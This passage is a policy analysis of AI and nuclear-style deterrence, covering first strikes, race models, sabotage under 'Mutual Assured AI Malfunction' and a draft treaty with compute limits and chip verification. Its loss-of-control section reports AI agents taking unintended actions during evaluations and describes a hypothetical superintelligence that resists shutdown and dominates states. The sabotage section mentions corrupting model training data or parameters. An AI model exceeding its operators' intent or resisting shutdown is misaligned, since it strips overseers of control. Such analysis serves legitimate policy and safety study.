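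To be confident of destroying all of a country's launchers, an attacker would have to be almost certain of destroying each one. Suppose the country has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each, independently. The chance of destroying them all is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. To raise that to 99 percent, the attacker would need a 99.99 percent chance against each launcher. In practice the failures would not be independent, since one faulty sensor could spoil many strikes at once, but the attacker would still have to estimate these probabilities without a rehearsal.

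The defender can also respond. Fearon lists decoys, which force the attacker to find and hit more targets, and commanders who decide by coin flip, whose choices no amount of intelligence can predict. The defender can cut its command systems off from outside networks and use printed code tables. A country that fears missile defences can smuggle bombs across the border or build a nuclear-powered torpedo like Russia's Poseidon. If submarines became easy to detect in the oceans, they could hide in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters cannot go. Disabling a command system works only temporarily, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons before the defender restored the system.

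These arguments imply that a safe first strike against the United States, Russia or China is very unlikely. They are weaker for small arsenals. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on four submarines and may have only one at sea at a time. If AI could find that submarine, Britain would need years to build an alternative. Fearon replies that the attacker also needs time to turn a new idea into working sensors and weapons. This is true, but the delay helps a small country only if it notices the threat and responds quickly.

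Limited evidence suggests that AI can threaten secret government networks. In an essay in the magazine Persuasion, Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, quotes the head of America's National Security Agency as saying that Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The essay gives no details of the test, and a classified network may be less well protected than a nuclear command system.

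Fear of a first strike can be dangerous even if the strike would fail. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that worried governments might be quicker to use their weapons in a crisis, and might hand part of the launch decision to AI to save time. The Soviet "dead hand" system, which automated part of the decision to retaliate, is a precedent. Fearon accepts that such fears are dangerous in a crisis and recommends making second-strike forces more robust, though this is expensive and could itself start an arms race.

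### AI outside human control

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports several incidents that year in which, during evaluations, AI agents took actions their operators had not intended. One occurred during AISI's own cyber testing.

The incidents are good evidence that developers do not fully control their current systems, but much weaker evidence that humanity could permanently lose control of AI. Permanent loss of control would require a system that is far more capable than today's, pursues aims that people do not share and resists every attempt to shut it down. Rendall and colleagues think such a system could dominate all states, including the one that built it. Miotti believes that superintelligence would almost inevitably be like this, because engineers train AI systems on data instead of writing their rules, and do not understand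 the result.

The lack of understanding of AI systems does not establish that a future system will have hostile aims or that nobody will find a way to control it, but it would make it difficult for developers to prove a system safe. Because the possible harm is so large, this difficulty is a reason for caution even if the chance of harm is small.

### The comparison property by property

| Property | Nuclear weapons | Powerful AI | Does the comparison hold? | What follows for policy |
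|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive effect | One bomb can destroy a city | So far, mainly disrupted services | Not yet | Base restrictions on abilities that tests have shown |
| Scarce inputs | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips | Partly | Control chips, but revise the limits often |
| Ease of copying | Each bomb needs new material | Anyone with the weights can copy them | No | Secure dangerous models before they leak |
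| Civilian use | Power stations are separate from bombs | The same model can do both kinds of work | No | Expect bans to have a high economic cost |
| Detectability | Plants, materials and tests leave traces | Data centres are visible, their work is not | Partly | Inspect the inside as well as the outside |
| Defence | Nothing reliably stops a large attack | Patches, monitoring and vaccines can help | No | Spend more on defence |
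| Speed of change | Basic designs are decades old | Abilities change within months | No | Let regulators update rules quickly |
| Acting by itself | People decide on its use | An agent can choose its own steps | No | Test and contain the system, not only its owner |

The comparison is most useful for scarce inputs. Hendrycks and colleagues liken AI chips to uranium, and both have a narrow supply chain that a few governments can control. A bomb requires a minimum amount of nuclear material, and the IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as an amount from which one might be made. AI has no fixed minimum, because better methods let developers do more with the same compute, as Sarvam 105B's lead over Apertus 8B illustrates. Miotti, who wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, admits that building it may eventually take so few resources that monitoring becomes impossible.

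The biggest difference from nuclear weapons is that AI models can be easily copied. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and fits on a cheap portable drive. A thief still needs chips to run it, so a superpower would gain more from a theft than a small state or a criminal group would. But the price of the Zero Energy runs suggests that cyberattacks do not take many chips. Haigh expects open-weight models to reach cyber abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027, assuming that their lag stays at four to six months.

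AI resembles nuclear weapons more closely in how easily it can be detected. The data centres that train frontier models use as much power as a small city, and the Federation of American Scientists has mapped the construction of one in the UAE from freely available satellite images. But Miles Brundage, in the same collection as Fearon, thinks that signals visible from outside are unlikely to reveal whether a centre is doing civilian or military work. Governments can also disagree about how powerful a model is, even if they know it exists. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than missiles, so two rivals may each believe they are stronger and expect to win a war.

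AI's ability to act by itself is a problem for deterrence as well as safety. A government deters an opponent by threatening something the opponent values, such as its cities or its hold on power. Nobody knows what threat would reliably restrain a superintelligent system. Governments can deter the people who build and run it, but only while those people control it.

### Why superintelligence might allow no balance

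A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all other states. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of military superiority. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could defeat its rivals in most conflicts, for example with a cyberweapon that destroys their infrastructure, but could not escape nuclear retaliation. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could escape retaliation too, so only this second level is a decisive strategic advantage over nuclear-armed rivals.

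Mutual assured destruction is stable partly because being behind matters so little. The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea, yet cannot safely invade it. In AI, a lead might grow. A country whose AI does better research gets better AI sooner, and could also use it to improve its sensors, missiles and factories. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think it likely that AI will produce a century of technological progress in a decade if countries do not agree to slow down. Epoch AI measured a lag of about four months for open-weight models in 2026. At ten times the normal pace, a four-month lag would equal more than three years of ordinary progress. That might be enough to matter in a war, but the calculation assumes that the lag stays the same and that armies can absorb new technology ten times faster.

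The laggard would also have no equivalent of a second strike. A few surviving nuclear warheads can destroy cities whatever the other side's technology, but a weaker AI might achieve nothing against stronger defences. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that the laggard instead threaten to sabotage the leader's project early. If the leader lost control of its system, the disaster would affect every country, even though no one had decided to attack.

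Expert opinion gives some support to the idea of very fast progress. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technology would advance more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. They were predicting something nobody has seen, and AI researchers are not necessarily good judges of how factories or armies work.

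Fearon objects that people often assume hypothetical AI could do anything physics permits. If it could, no defence would work, but racing to build it would also be pointless, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power. He asks instead what superintelligence would still struggle to do. It could not predict wars years ahead, because it would lack the information, and it could not make thousands of people in a defence industry agree on how to change their work. These limits do not rule out a decisive strategic advantage, but they suggest that a sudden one is less likely than subnuclear dominance, which needs no perfect first strike.

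### The case that AI is more like electricity

Some sceptics reject the nuclear comparison altogether. In *Engines of Power* (2023), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe treat AI as a general-purpose technology, one that improves over time and is useful in almost every industry. Their main historical example is electricity, which changed warfare profoundly but broadly and slowly, with much of the benefit coming indirectly through more productive industry. In their view, such technologies favour armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry in the field, and inventing the technology first matters less than diffusion, the process by which factories, offices and armies learn to use it.

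Fearon reaches a similar conclusion about conventional war. If AI produced a brilliant design for a drone swarm, someone would still have to build the factories, train the units and settle many disputes about budgets and responsibilities. He thinks AI's greatest military effect may come from making the defence industry more efficient, and that this depends more on a country's government and society than on its AI. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, describes very advanced AI as "cognitive infrastructure" that could reduce misunderstandings between states, not merely as a weapon.

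Hendrycks and colleagues answer that electricity is a poor guide to AI because the comparison leaves out the danger to national security. How well the comparison holds depends partly on which danger one has in mind. A tank factory needs years to adopt AI, but the Astra models needed no factory or trained soldiers to break into Zero Energy. In cyberspace, the delay between having a model and using it can be days.

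The sceptics are therefore probably right about most of warfare for the next several years, but probably wrong about hacking. Biological weapons fall in between, because AI can supply the knowledge quickly but the laboratory work still takes skill and time. If AI research speeds up as much as some forecasters expect, the comparison with electricity will become less useful, though robots and factories will still take time to build.

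### A country with neither kind of weapon

Britain, France and India have nuclear weapons. Most other middle powers have neither nuclear weapons nor frontier AI, although Japan, South Korea and NATO's non-nuclear members can rely on an American promise of nuclear protection. Fearon's reassuring argument is about nuclear-armed states. Subnuclear dominance would be enough to coerce an unprotected country, so a strategic monopoly matters less to such a country.

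Early and skilful use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and AI could give a middle power's neighbour a similar military advantage. But Fearon guesses that AI would on balance favour defenders, since attackers have to cross open ground where better sensors can find them. If he is right, a middle power could gain a lot from buying drones and sensors and learning to use them well.

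Cyberattacks are the more immediate problem, and threats of retaliation offer little protection against them. A government cannot punish an attacker it has not identified, and Canada and Britain had not named the attackers when they announced the autumn breaches. As open-weight models improve, more of the attackers may be criminals with no territory to threaten.

Defence is worth much more. According to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, the NCSC's annual report found that 88 percent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or stolen login details. Haigh's advice after the Zero Energy test was also mostly conventional: fix known flaws within hours, disconnect old systems that cannot be updated, protect administrators' accounts and rehearse recovery. These measures require staff and money, but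 not a national model. The British government was still vulnerable in November despite having the NCSC to advise it.

AI can also help with defence. At AISI's median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra, a government could run 100 simulated attacks on copies of its own networks for about $17,000, excluding the cost of staff to set up the attacks and fix the weaknesses they found. If open-weight models stay four to six months behind frontier models, a country with early access to the frontier has that long to find weaknesses before criminals can use comparable tools. A country that loses access, as Britain did for a time with new models, loses part of that head start. A government would therefore usually get more security from reliable access and a good testing team than from training its own model.

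Models of the size that national programmes build have almost no deterrent value. North Korea's few warheads deter a superpower because each could destroy a city, however many warheads the other side has. The value of an AI weapon depends much more on how it compares with the opponent's defences. A government that wanted to threaten cyber retaliation would be better off downloading one of the stronger open-weight models than building its own.

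## Racing, sabotage and siding with a superpower

If a national AI model deters nobody, a middle power's safety depends largely on what the United States and China do to each other. Three accounts of their behaviour start from almost the same fear, that one country will build superintelligence first and dominate the rest. They reach different conclusions because they differ on how a frightened rival would respond.

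### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues call their model Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. They reason that if one country approaches superintelligence, its rivals expect disaster, because the leader may either lose control of the system or keep control and use it against them. The rivals can sabotage the project fairly easily, and the leader cannot fully protect it. A leader who understands this does not make the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues think the superpowers are already in this position, without any treaty.

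Sabotage could escalate in steps. A rival would begin by spying. Its hackers, or insiders it had bribed or blackmailed, could then quietly corrupt the training data or the model's parameters, so that the finished model performed worse than its developers expected. The precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. If this failed, the rival could openly attack cooling systems and power stations with cyberweapons, then bomb data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. The leader could bury its data centres, but construction would take three to five times as long and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and insiders could still get in.

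Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to keep this standoff stable. The superpowers would agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. The superpowers would also make clear which actions would provoke which response, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that rivals could tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service.

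### Whether the threat would work

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides the argument into three claims and gives a probability for each. Delaney works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, and takes the United States as the leader. The chance that Beijing would expect to lose nearly all its power is 70 percent. If it did, the chance that its sabotage would set American AI back by half a year or more is 60 percent. If that happened too, the chance that Washington would give way is again 60 percent:

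0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

The estimates can be multiplied because each later one assumes that the earlier claims hold. The result is sensitive to these estimates, falling to 15 percent if each is lowered by ten percentage points and rising to 39 percent if each is raised by ten. Even 39 percent is far less confidence than Hendrycks and colleagues express when they call MAIM the default.

The threat works only if rivals notice the danger in time. Delaney expects Chinese spies to follow American projects closely, but thinks it is much harder to predict what an unprecedented system would let its owner do. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* compares the problem with detecting the first Soviet nuclear test. British and American aircraft caught radioactive particles from the test on paper filters, and some senior officials in Washington still did not believe it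 had happened. An AI breakthrough leaves no such trace, and DeepSeek's progress shocked Americans.

Rivals also have no obvious moment to act, because a leader can add chips and automate its research gradually enough that no single step looks worth a war. Delaney replies that uncertainty about what rivals will tolerate can make a leader cautious, and that small early attacks would show roughly where the limits are. This conflicts with part of the MAIM plan, because Hendrycks and colleagues recommend cyberattacks that look like ordinary technical faults, and a victim that mistakes an attack for a fault receives no warning.

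Critics also doubt that sabotage would achieve enough, since the leader could spread training across many sites or move it underground. Delaney answers that most computing power is still in a few large and vulnerable centres, and that moving it would give China time to catch up. China could also claim to have planted hidden flaws in American models, which might make the US armed forces afraid to use them even if the claim was false. Sabotage is easier than a nuclear first strike, because it only has to cause delay and can leave many targets standing. But backup copies of the models and the engineers' knowledge would survive, so the attacks would have to continue.

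The greatest difficulty is making the threat believable. China would be attacking a nuclear-armed country, and Delaney points out that Washington might mistake a conventional long-range missile for a nuclear one. China also has a record of issuing stern warnings with little follow-through. It could show that it was serious by starting with minor attacks and slowly escalating, but the precedents are discouraging for MAIM. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not do it. Stuxnet and Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor were attacks on countries without nuclear weapons. Covert interference with a rival's AI therefore seems likely, but it may not stop a determined superpower.

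### The trust dilemma

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual case for an American race to superintelligence is undermined by its own assumptions. These are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, know what is at stake and care above all about survival. If both are true, America's rivals also know about the advantage and have good reason to attack before the American project is finished. In a war game the paper cites, the countries that were behind regularly went to war, though this is weak evidence about real governments because players in a game risk nothing.

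The same assumptions make a loss of control more likely. To beat every army and every competing AI, a system would have to improve extremely fast, which would leave little time to work out how to control it. Success would also be dangerous at home, because the few people in charge of such a system could overpower their own country's institutions. If spies can steal the research, the lead disappears, but security strong enough to stop them gives rivals more reason to use force.

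Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would prefer to hold back, provided the other did too. In their example, the first country's payoffs are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| First country holds back | 10 | 0 |
| First country races | 2 | 1 |

Each country does best by copying the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, racing would be better whatever the rival did. If q is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is the better choice when:

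10q > 2q + (1 − q), so q > 1/9

With these payoffs, an 11 percent chance of restraint is enough. But the numbers are only illustrative. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the country would need to be more than 50 percent confident.

A lack of trust can start a race that both sides consider reckless. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building it to below 10 percent would reverse the decision, so Katzke and Futerman put their hopes in verification. They expect inspectors to distinguish a superintelligence project easily from civilian AI. This seems optimistic, since several American companies are pursuing superhuman AI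 with the same general-purpose models that they sell to the public.

The argument also requires both governments to accept its premises. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns that some states may see AI development as a winner-takes-all contest while others see it as an ordinary technology race that needs no nuclear-style agreement. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence. That is good news, but a government that does not expect superintelligence has little reason to admit inspectors to prevent it.

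### When stopping beats racing

How much a state must fear losing control before it stops is something Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, try to calculate. In their model, which has not been through peer review, two states each choose to race or to pause. There are three possible payoffs:

- A state that wins safely gets 1.

- A state that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − W. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser shares all the benefits) to 1 (it gets nothing).

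- If the winner loses control, both states get −C.

A winner that paused is always safe. A winner that raced stays safe with probability s, which Roussel and colleagues set at 0.85, leaving a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, and the size of the improvement depends on B = (1 − s)/σ, where σ is the uncertainty about what building superintelligence takes. If p is a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, it should pause under these conditions:

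If the rival pauses: C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^−B) × (1 − p) − 1

If the rival races: C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × (1 − p) − 1

If two equally matched states (p = 0.5) compete in a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1) with low uncertainty (σ = 0.1), then B = 1.5. If both pause, each has an expected payoff of 0.5. A state that races against a paused rival wins about 82 percent of the time and has an expected payoff of 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). When the rival pauses, pausing is therefore better if C exceeds about 1.59, meaning that losing control is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. When the rival races, pausing is better only if C exceeds about 8.86. The table gives one state's expected payoff for three values of C.

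| C | Both pause | It races alone | It pauses alone | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Race whatever the rival does |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.18 | Copy the rival |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Pause whatever the rival does |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma and the middle row is Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. Much of the disagreement about racing is therefore about how bad a loss of control would be. A more pessimistic racing model from the research institute RAND suggests that incentives will favour acceleration until governments create ways to coordinate, which require a shared understanding of the risks.

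When one state leads, the two should pause at different values of C. If the leader would win 88 percent of the time when both make the same choice, it should pause once C passes about 1.35, whatever the laggard does. The laggard should join the pause only when C passes about 3.56. Between those values the leader pauses and the laggard keeps racing, so an American lead could make Washington readier to pause than Beijing. Greater uncertainty helps both sides pause. For equally matched states, doubling σ lowers one threshold from 1.59 to 0.76 and the other from 8.86 to 2.16.

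The model's "moratorium" is closer to slow, careful development than to a ban. After a mutual pause, one of the two states still wins with a perfectly safe superintelligence, and a state that pauses alone can still beat a racing rival. The model therefore supports the claim that caution can be in a state's own interest, but it leaves out the difficulty of keeping up a ban for decades.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see C as high, and cite open letters, opinion polls and President Biden's 2023 safety order. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Anyone who takes human extinction seriously as a possible result would probably put C far above 9, so governments are likely to disagree more sharply about the 15 percent than about C.

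### Three outcomes and the Vassal's Wager

In all three models, other countries have no active role. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (Amadori, Alfour and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens to those countries if no international agreement prevents dangerous AI. One co-author, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, campaigns for such an agreement.

They argue that once AI automates the main bottlenecks in AI research, a country's strength in everything strategic will depend on how good its best AI is at improving AI. They therefore expect the superpowers to race, with three possible outcomes: one superpower wins permanent dominance, a laggard that expects to lose attacks and starts a major war, or people lose control of the AI, which could lead to human extinction.

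Middle powers can neither win this race nor stop it alone. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could withhold chips and equipment, but Amadori and colleagues expect the superpowers to replace these suppliers within a few years. That seems too dismissive, because a delay of that length could be decisive in a race as fast as the one they model. The embargo would have to start early, however, since chips already in use would keep working. Nuclear-armed middle powers could threaten to use their weapons, but they could not carry out such a threat in small steps, and few leaders would believe that Britain or France would risk destruction over a foreign training run.

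Many countries would then choose what Amadori and colleagues call the Vassal's Wager, backing one superpower and hoping it wins. For the wager to succeed, that superpower must win the AI race, keep control of its AI, avoid a war with its rivals, and then respect its ally's sovereignty when nobody can force it to. If each of these had a 70 percent chance, given the ones before, the chance of success would be 0.7⁴ ≈ 24 percent.

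A neutral country would also suffer from a great-power war or an uncontrolled superintelligence, so these dangers do not make siding with a superpower worse than staying neutral. Choosing a patron mainly changes how the winner treats the country, how exposed the country is to attack and how much it helps to speed up the race. Siding with a superpower is therefore a bad bet only compared with something that reduces the shared dangers, which is why the argument leads towards a treaty.

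Chatham House is less pessimistic about siding with a superpower and describes the UAE as "a valued partner, not a vassal state". Both views can be right at different times. The UAE has leverage while American companies need its money and electricity, but a country with superintelligence might need neither.

### Whether access to AI decides everything

The bleak conclusions depend on a lead that keeps growing, which better AI does not guarantee. If the leader's AI is 20 percent better than the laggard's and both improve by the same percentage each year, the leader stays 20 percent ahead. The percentage gap widens only if better AI also improves at a faster rate. For example, if each AI's annual growth rate is 50 percent multiplied by its current level, and the laggard starts at 1 and the leader at 1.2, the leader is nearly 80 percent ahead after three years. Even then, a laggard that stole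 the leader's model could close most of the gap at once. Open-weight models are still only months behind, so there is little sign of a runaway lead so far.

RAND has modelled competing blocs by the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware and capital they have. In some simulations the blocs move towards balance, and in others the gap becomes irreversible. A country can also pull ahead by using AI widely and reinvesting the profits, even if its models are no better. This weakens the premise that one factor decides everything, but middle powers can take only limited comfort from it, because the superpowers also have most of the hardware and capital. In *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, RAND says the gap between middle powers and great powers may grow, contrary to what many middle powers hope.

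The single-factor premise is reasonable for a world in which AI does nearly all AI research and its inventions quickly become weapons, but it describes 2026 poorly because factories, electricity and armies' ability to adapt still matter a great deal. Amadori and colleagues also consider a plateau in AI progress. They expect middle powers to suffer in that case too, because foreign companies could automate much of their economies and reduce their diplomatic influence.

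### Promises to respect sovereignty

The last condition of the Vassal's Wager would be easier to meet if a superpower could bind itself in advance. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. A promise of this kind is believable only if:

Cost of breaking the promise > gain from breaking it

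Superintelligence would change both sides of this inequality. The winner would have far more to gain, and less to lose because other countries could no longer punish it. A country's intentions can also change when its government changes or its leaders get used to power. American policy on foreign access to AI models changed several times between June and October 2026 under the same president.

Public pledges do little under these conditions, since American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. Spending money to show good faith is no better, because an aggressive government would also spend it to avoid an attack until it was strong enough to dominate. Patell and Guest see more promise in an escrow, in which the United States would hand over valuable assets and get them back only if it kept its word. This would be hard to arrange, because the assets would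 have to be worth more than world domination.

More ambitiously, Forethought recommends AI that refuses to help subjugate other countries. In the simplest version, a developer would write this principle into the document that defines how its model should behave. To turn the principle into a guarantee, engineers would have to make models refuse reliably, which they cannot yet do, and other countries would have to check the known models and rule out secret ones. Even a harmless-looking system could invent technology that helped with a conquest.

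Patell and Guest are more hopeful about partial reassurance. An adversary may doubt that total dominance is possible, that the United States will achieve it, and that the United States would use it for conquest. If it gives each of these a 50 percent chance, assuming the previous ones are true, it sees a 12.5 percent chance of being conquered. Measures that halve the perceived chance that the United States would use its dominance for conquest reduce the overall risk to about 6 percent, which might be enough to prevent a war.

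That reasoning is less useful to allies. Washington has a strong reason to reassure China, which could attack, but a much weaker one to reassure Canada or Japan. An ally also needs the promise to be kept, while a promise to an adversary only has to prevent an attack. An ally has the best chance of getting a promise if it asks early, while the superpower still wants the ally's chipmaking equipment, land or electricity.

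### Data centres as targets

A country that hosts data centres in exchange for access may become a target. Under MAIM, a rival attacks the places where the leader develops its most advanced AI, wherever they are. A site in a smaller country could be a more tempting target, since bombing it is less likely to bring nuclear retaliation than bombing one in the United States. Iran's attack on Amazon's data centres in the UAE shows that a hostile state will strike American-owned data centres abroad, though it is not an example of MAIM, because Iran was not competing for superintelligence.

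The risk that a rival will attack a data centre depends on what the centre does and who protects the host country. A rival has little reason to attack a centre that runs a model to answer questions for local hospitals, but one that trains frontier models is an obvious target. This distinction will blur as companies use AI agents for research, because running those agents also advances the frontier. NATO membership protects Norway better against missiles and bombs than against covert sabotage. If the data centre shares a power station with a nearby city, a cyberattack on the station could cut off the city's power too.

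Hosts can reduce the danger through the contract. They could require the operator to use a remote site with its own power supply and to disclose whether it trains frontier models there. They could also restrict the centre to serving customers and invite foreign inspectors to confirm this, though an American operator would probably object and might offer less access in return.

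## A treaty led by the United States and China

Inspections at one data centre can reassure a rival only about that centre, but a treaty could extend them to every large AI computing site in the world. The fullest published draft is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, expects superintelligence built with anything like present methods to cause human extinction. The paper proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people go on using existing models. It describes the numbers in the draft's fifteen articles as best guesses that need further study.

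### Limits on training

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of models older than the treaty | Banned above 10^23 FLOP |

At the chip speed and rental prices assumed earlier, a run of 10^22 FLOP costs about $14,000–28,000 and one of 10^24 FLOP about $1.4–2.8 million. The upper limit is less than a sixth of the compute used to train the larger Apertus model.

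Before starting a training run in the middle band, a developer must report its code, its data and the compute it expects to use. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then both approve the run in writing. The developer may use only methods on an approved list, and the treaty's technical agency can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities. The agency can also exempt uses it considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medicine, even above the upper limit.

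By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10^24 FLOP of training compute. Nobody could withdraw the models whose weights are public, so the draft treaty lets people keep running them and limits only how much further anyone trains them.

The draft limits compute because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and finding out afterwards may be too late. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take either, so MIRI calls its threshold a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is not enough. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff. Existing laws start at higher levels and impose much weaker requirements. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold for "systemic risk" at 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 defines frontier models as those above 10^26. The low limit makes sense to someone who already believes the danger is real,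 but a government that doubts it would mainly see the medicines and productivity it was giving up.

### Better algorithms and banned research

A fixed limit becomes weaker as developers learn to do more with the same compute. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, the largest legal run after t years is worth as much as a run of this size on the first day:

Equivalent compute = 10^24 × g^t FLOP

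Scher and colleagues use an estimate of g = 3. After five years, a run at the legal limit would then be equivalent to 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, about half of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. In a later analysis, from December 2025, MIRI suggests that "catch-up" progress might be as fast as 60-fold a year. At that rate, a run at the limit would be equivalent to 6 × 10^25 FLOP after one year, close to the estimate for GPT-5. Catch-up progress means reproducing abilities that some model already has, so the higher figure probably overstates how fast developers would reach new ones.

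The draft therefore restricts research as well as compute. The restrictions cover research on better ways to train general-purpose models, methods for training across many separate sites, and the design and manufacture of faster AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities. Each country would police its own researchers, while American and Chinese officials would interview former researchers on restricted topics, track their jobs and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

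This is probably the hardest part of the treaty to verify. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a new approach to AI might need only a few people with ordinary computers. It is also difficult to separate banned research from permitted research, since a better way to train a chemistry model may work just as well for a language model. Even if the ban cut progress to 20 percent a year, the limit would become about six times weaker in a decade. The agency can lower the thresholds immediately, but the change lasts only thirty days unless the superpowers approve it. Each reduction also brings smaller computers under the treaty. Monitoring consumers' computers may be impossible, and Scher and colleagues do not consider it morally desirable.

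They also accept that an authoritarian government could misuse the power to track chips and researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence.

### Finding the chips

Under the draft, any group of connected or co-located AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. Large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site, but would still own them and could use them remotely.

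The draft's timetable starts with the largest clusters:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Time to train with 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for finding all clusters above this size | Useful methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Satellites, power data, sales records |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, interviews, inspections |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Compulsory reporting, inspections, black-market monitoring |
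| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Compulsory reporting, payments to owners, sting operations |

The time estimates assume that chips run about two and a half times as fast as in the earlier cost estimates, a cautious choice for a treaty. Satellites can detect the transmission lines that supply the largest sites. Inspectors would also visit places that use similar amounts of power, such as aluminium smelters, to check that nobody has converted them into data centres. Most AI chips are in relatively few large facilities, so governments could secure them quickly.

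The deadlines leave a gap for mid-sized clusters. A cluster of 900 chips could finish a forbidden run in 13 days, but the authorities have until Day 100 to find it. Scher and colleagues want governments to start tracking clusters before the treaty begins, but only those above 1,000 chips, which would not close the gap. Article V of the draft is stricter than the timetable, giving countries 120 days to collect every cluster. Two years looks more realistic for the smallest clusters, because Scher and colleagues expect those with fewer than about 100 chips to be quite difficult to find.

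New chips are easier to track than existing ones, because their production depends on a few suppliers such as TSMC, ASML and three makers of specialised memory. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to its declared facility, and factories they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The superpowers could also limit total production so no country could stockpile chips and then leave the treaty.

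Hidden clusters would still be possible. According to MIRI's summary of its papers for ICML 2026, Robi Rahman found that developers could exceed any existing or proposed compute limit by using hardware in units too small to trigger monitoring. Rahman recommends tracking chips more closely, limiting unregistered hardware and rewarding whistleblowers. The draft forbids retaliation against whistleblowers and offers them asylum. It also allows up to 20 inspections of suspected sites per country each year, with access within 24 hours. One of these measures would have a fair chance of exposing a large secret programme, which would need suppliers, technicians and electricity, but a small one built up slowly might well escape detection.

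### Checking how the chips are used

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its work on verification explains that inspectors would count the chips in each declared facility, look for signs of tampering and audit the site's security. They would then have to confirm that nobody was using the chips for a banned training run. The IAEA has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites, but a camera cannot show what a chip is calculating.

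With 2025 methods, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running one. Inspectors could therefore require slow cables, which would leave the chips useful for running existing models but nearly useless for large-scale training. Instruments would measure power, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare what their chips had computed, and the agency would rerun some of that work to check that the results matched. If no method gave enough certainty, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

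Eventually the chips could report their own use or shut down on command. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developing secure enough mechanisms would take two to five years. Until then, inspectors have to be on site, where they might learn military or commercial secrets. To limit this risk, the draft requires supervision of their access to data, forbids them to take storage devices away and allows more automated checks at sensitive sites.

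MIRI's 2026 papers describe three techniques that would reveal even less:

- Software can recognise training from a chip's memory use and power consumption without reading the data on it.

- A device on the cables into and out of a facility can record a hash, a short fingerprint of the data. Auditors can later ask the operator to send the same inputs again and compare fingerprints without seeing the contents.

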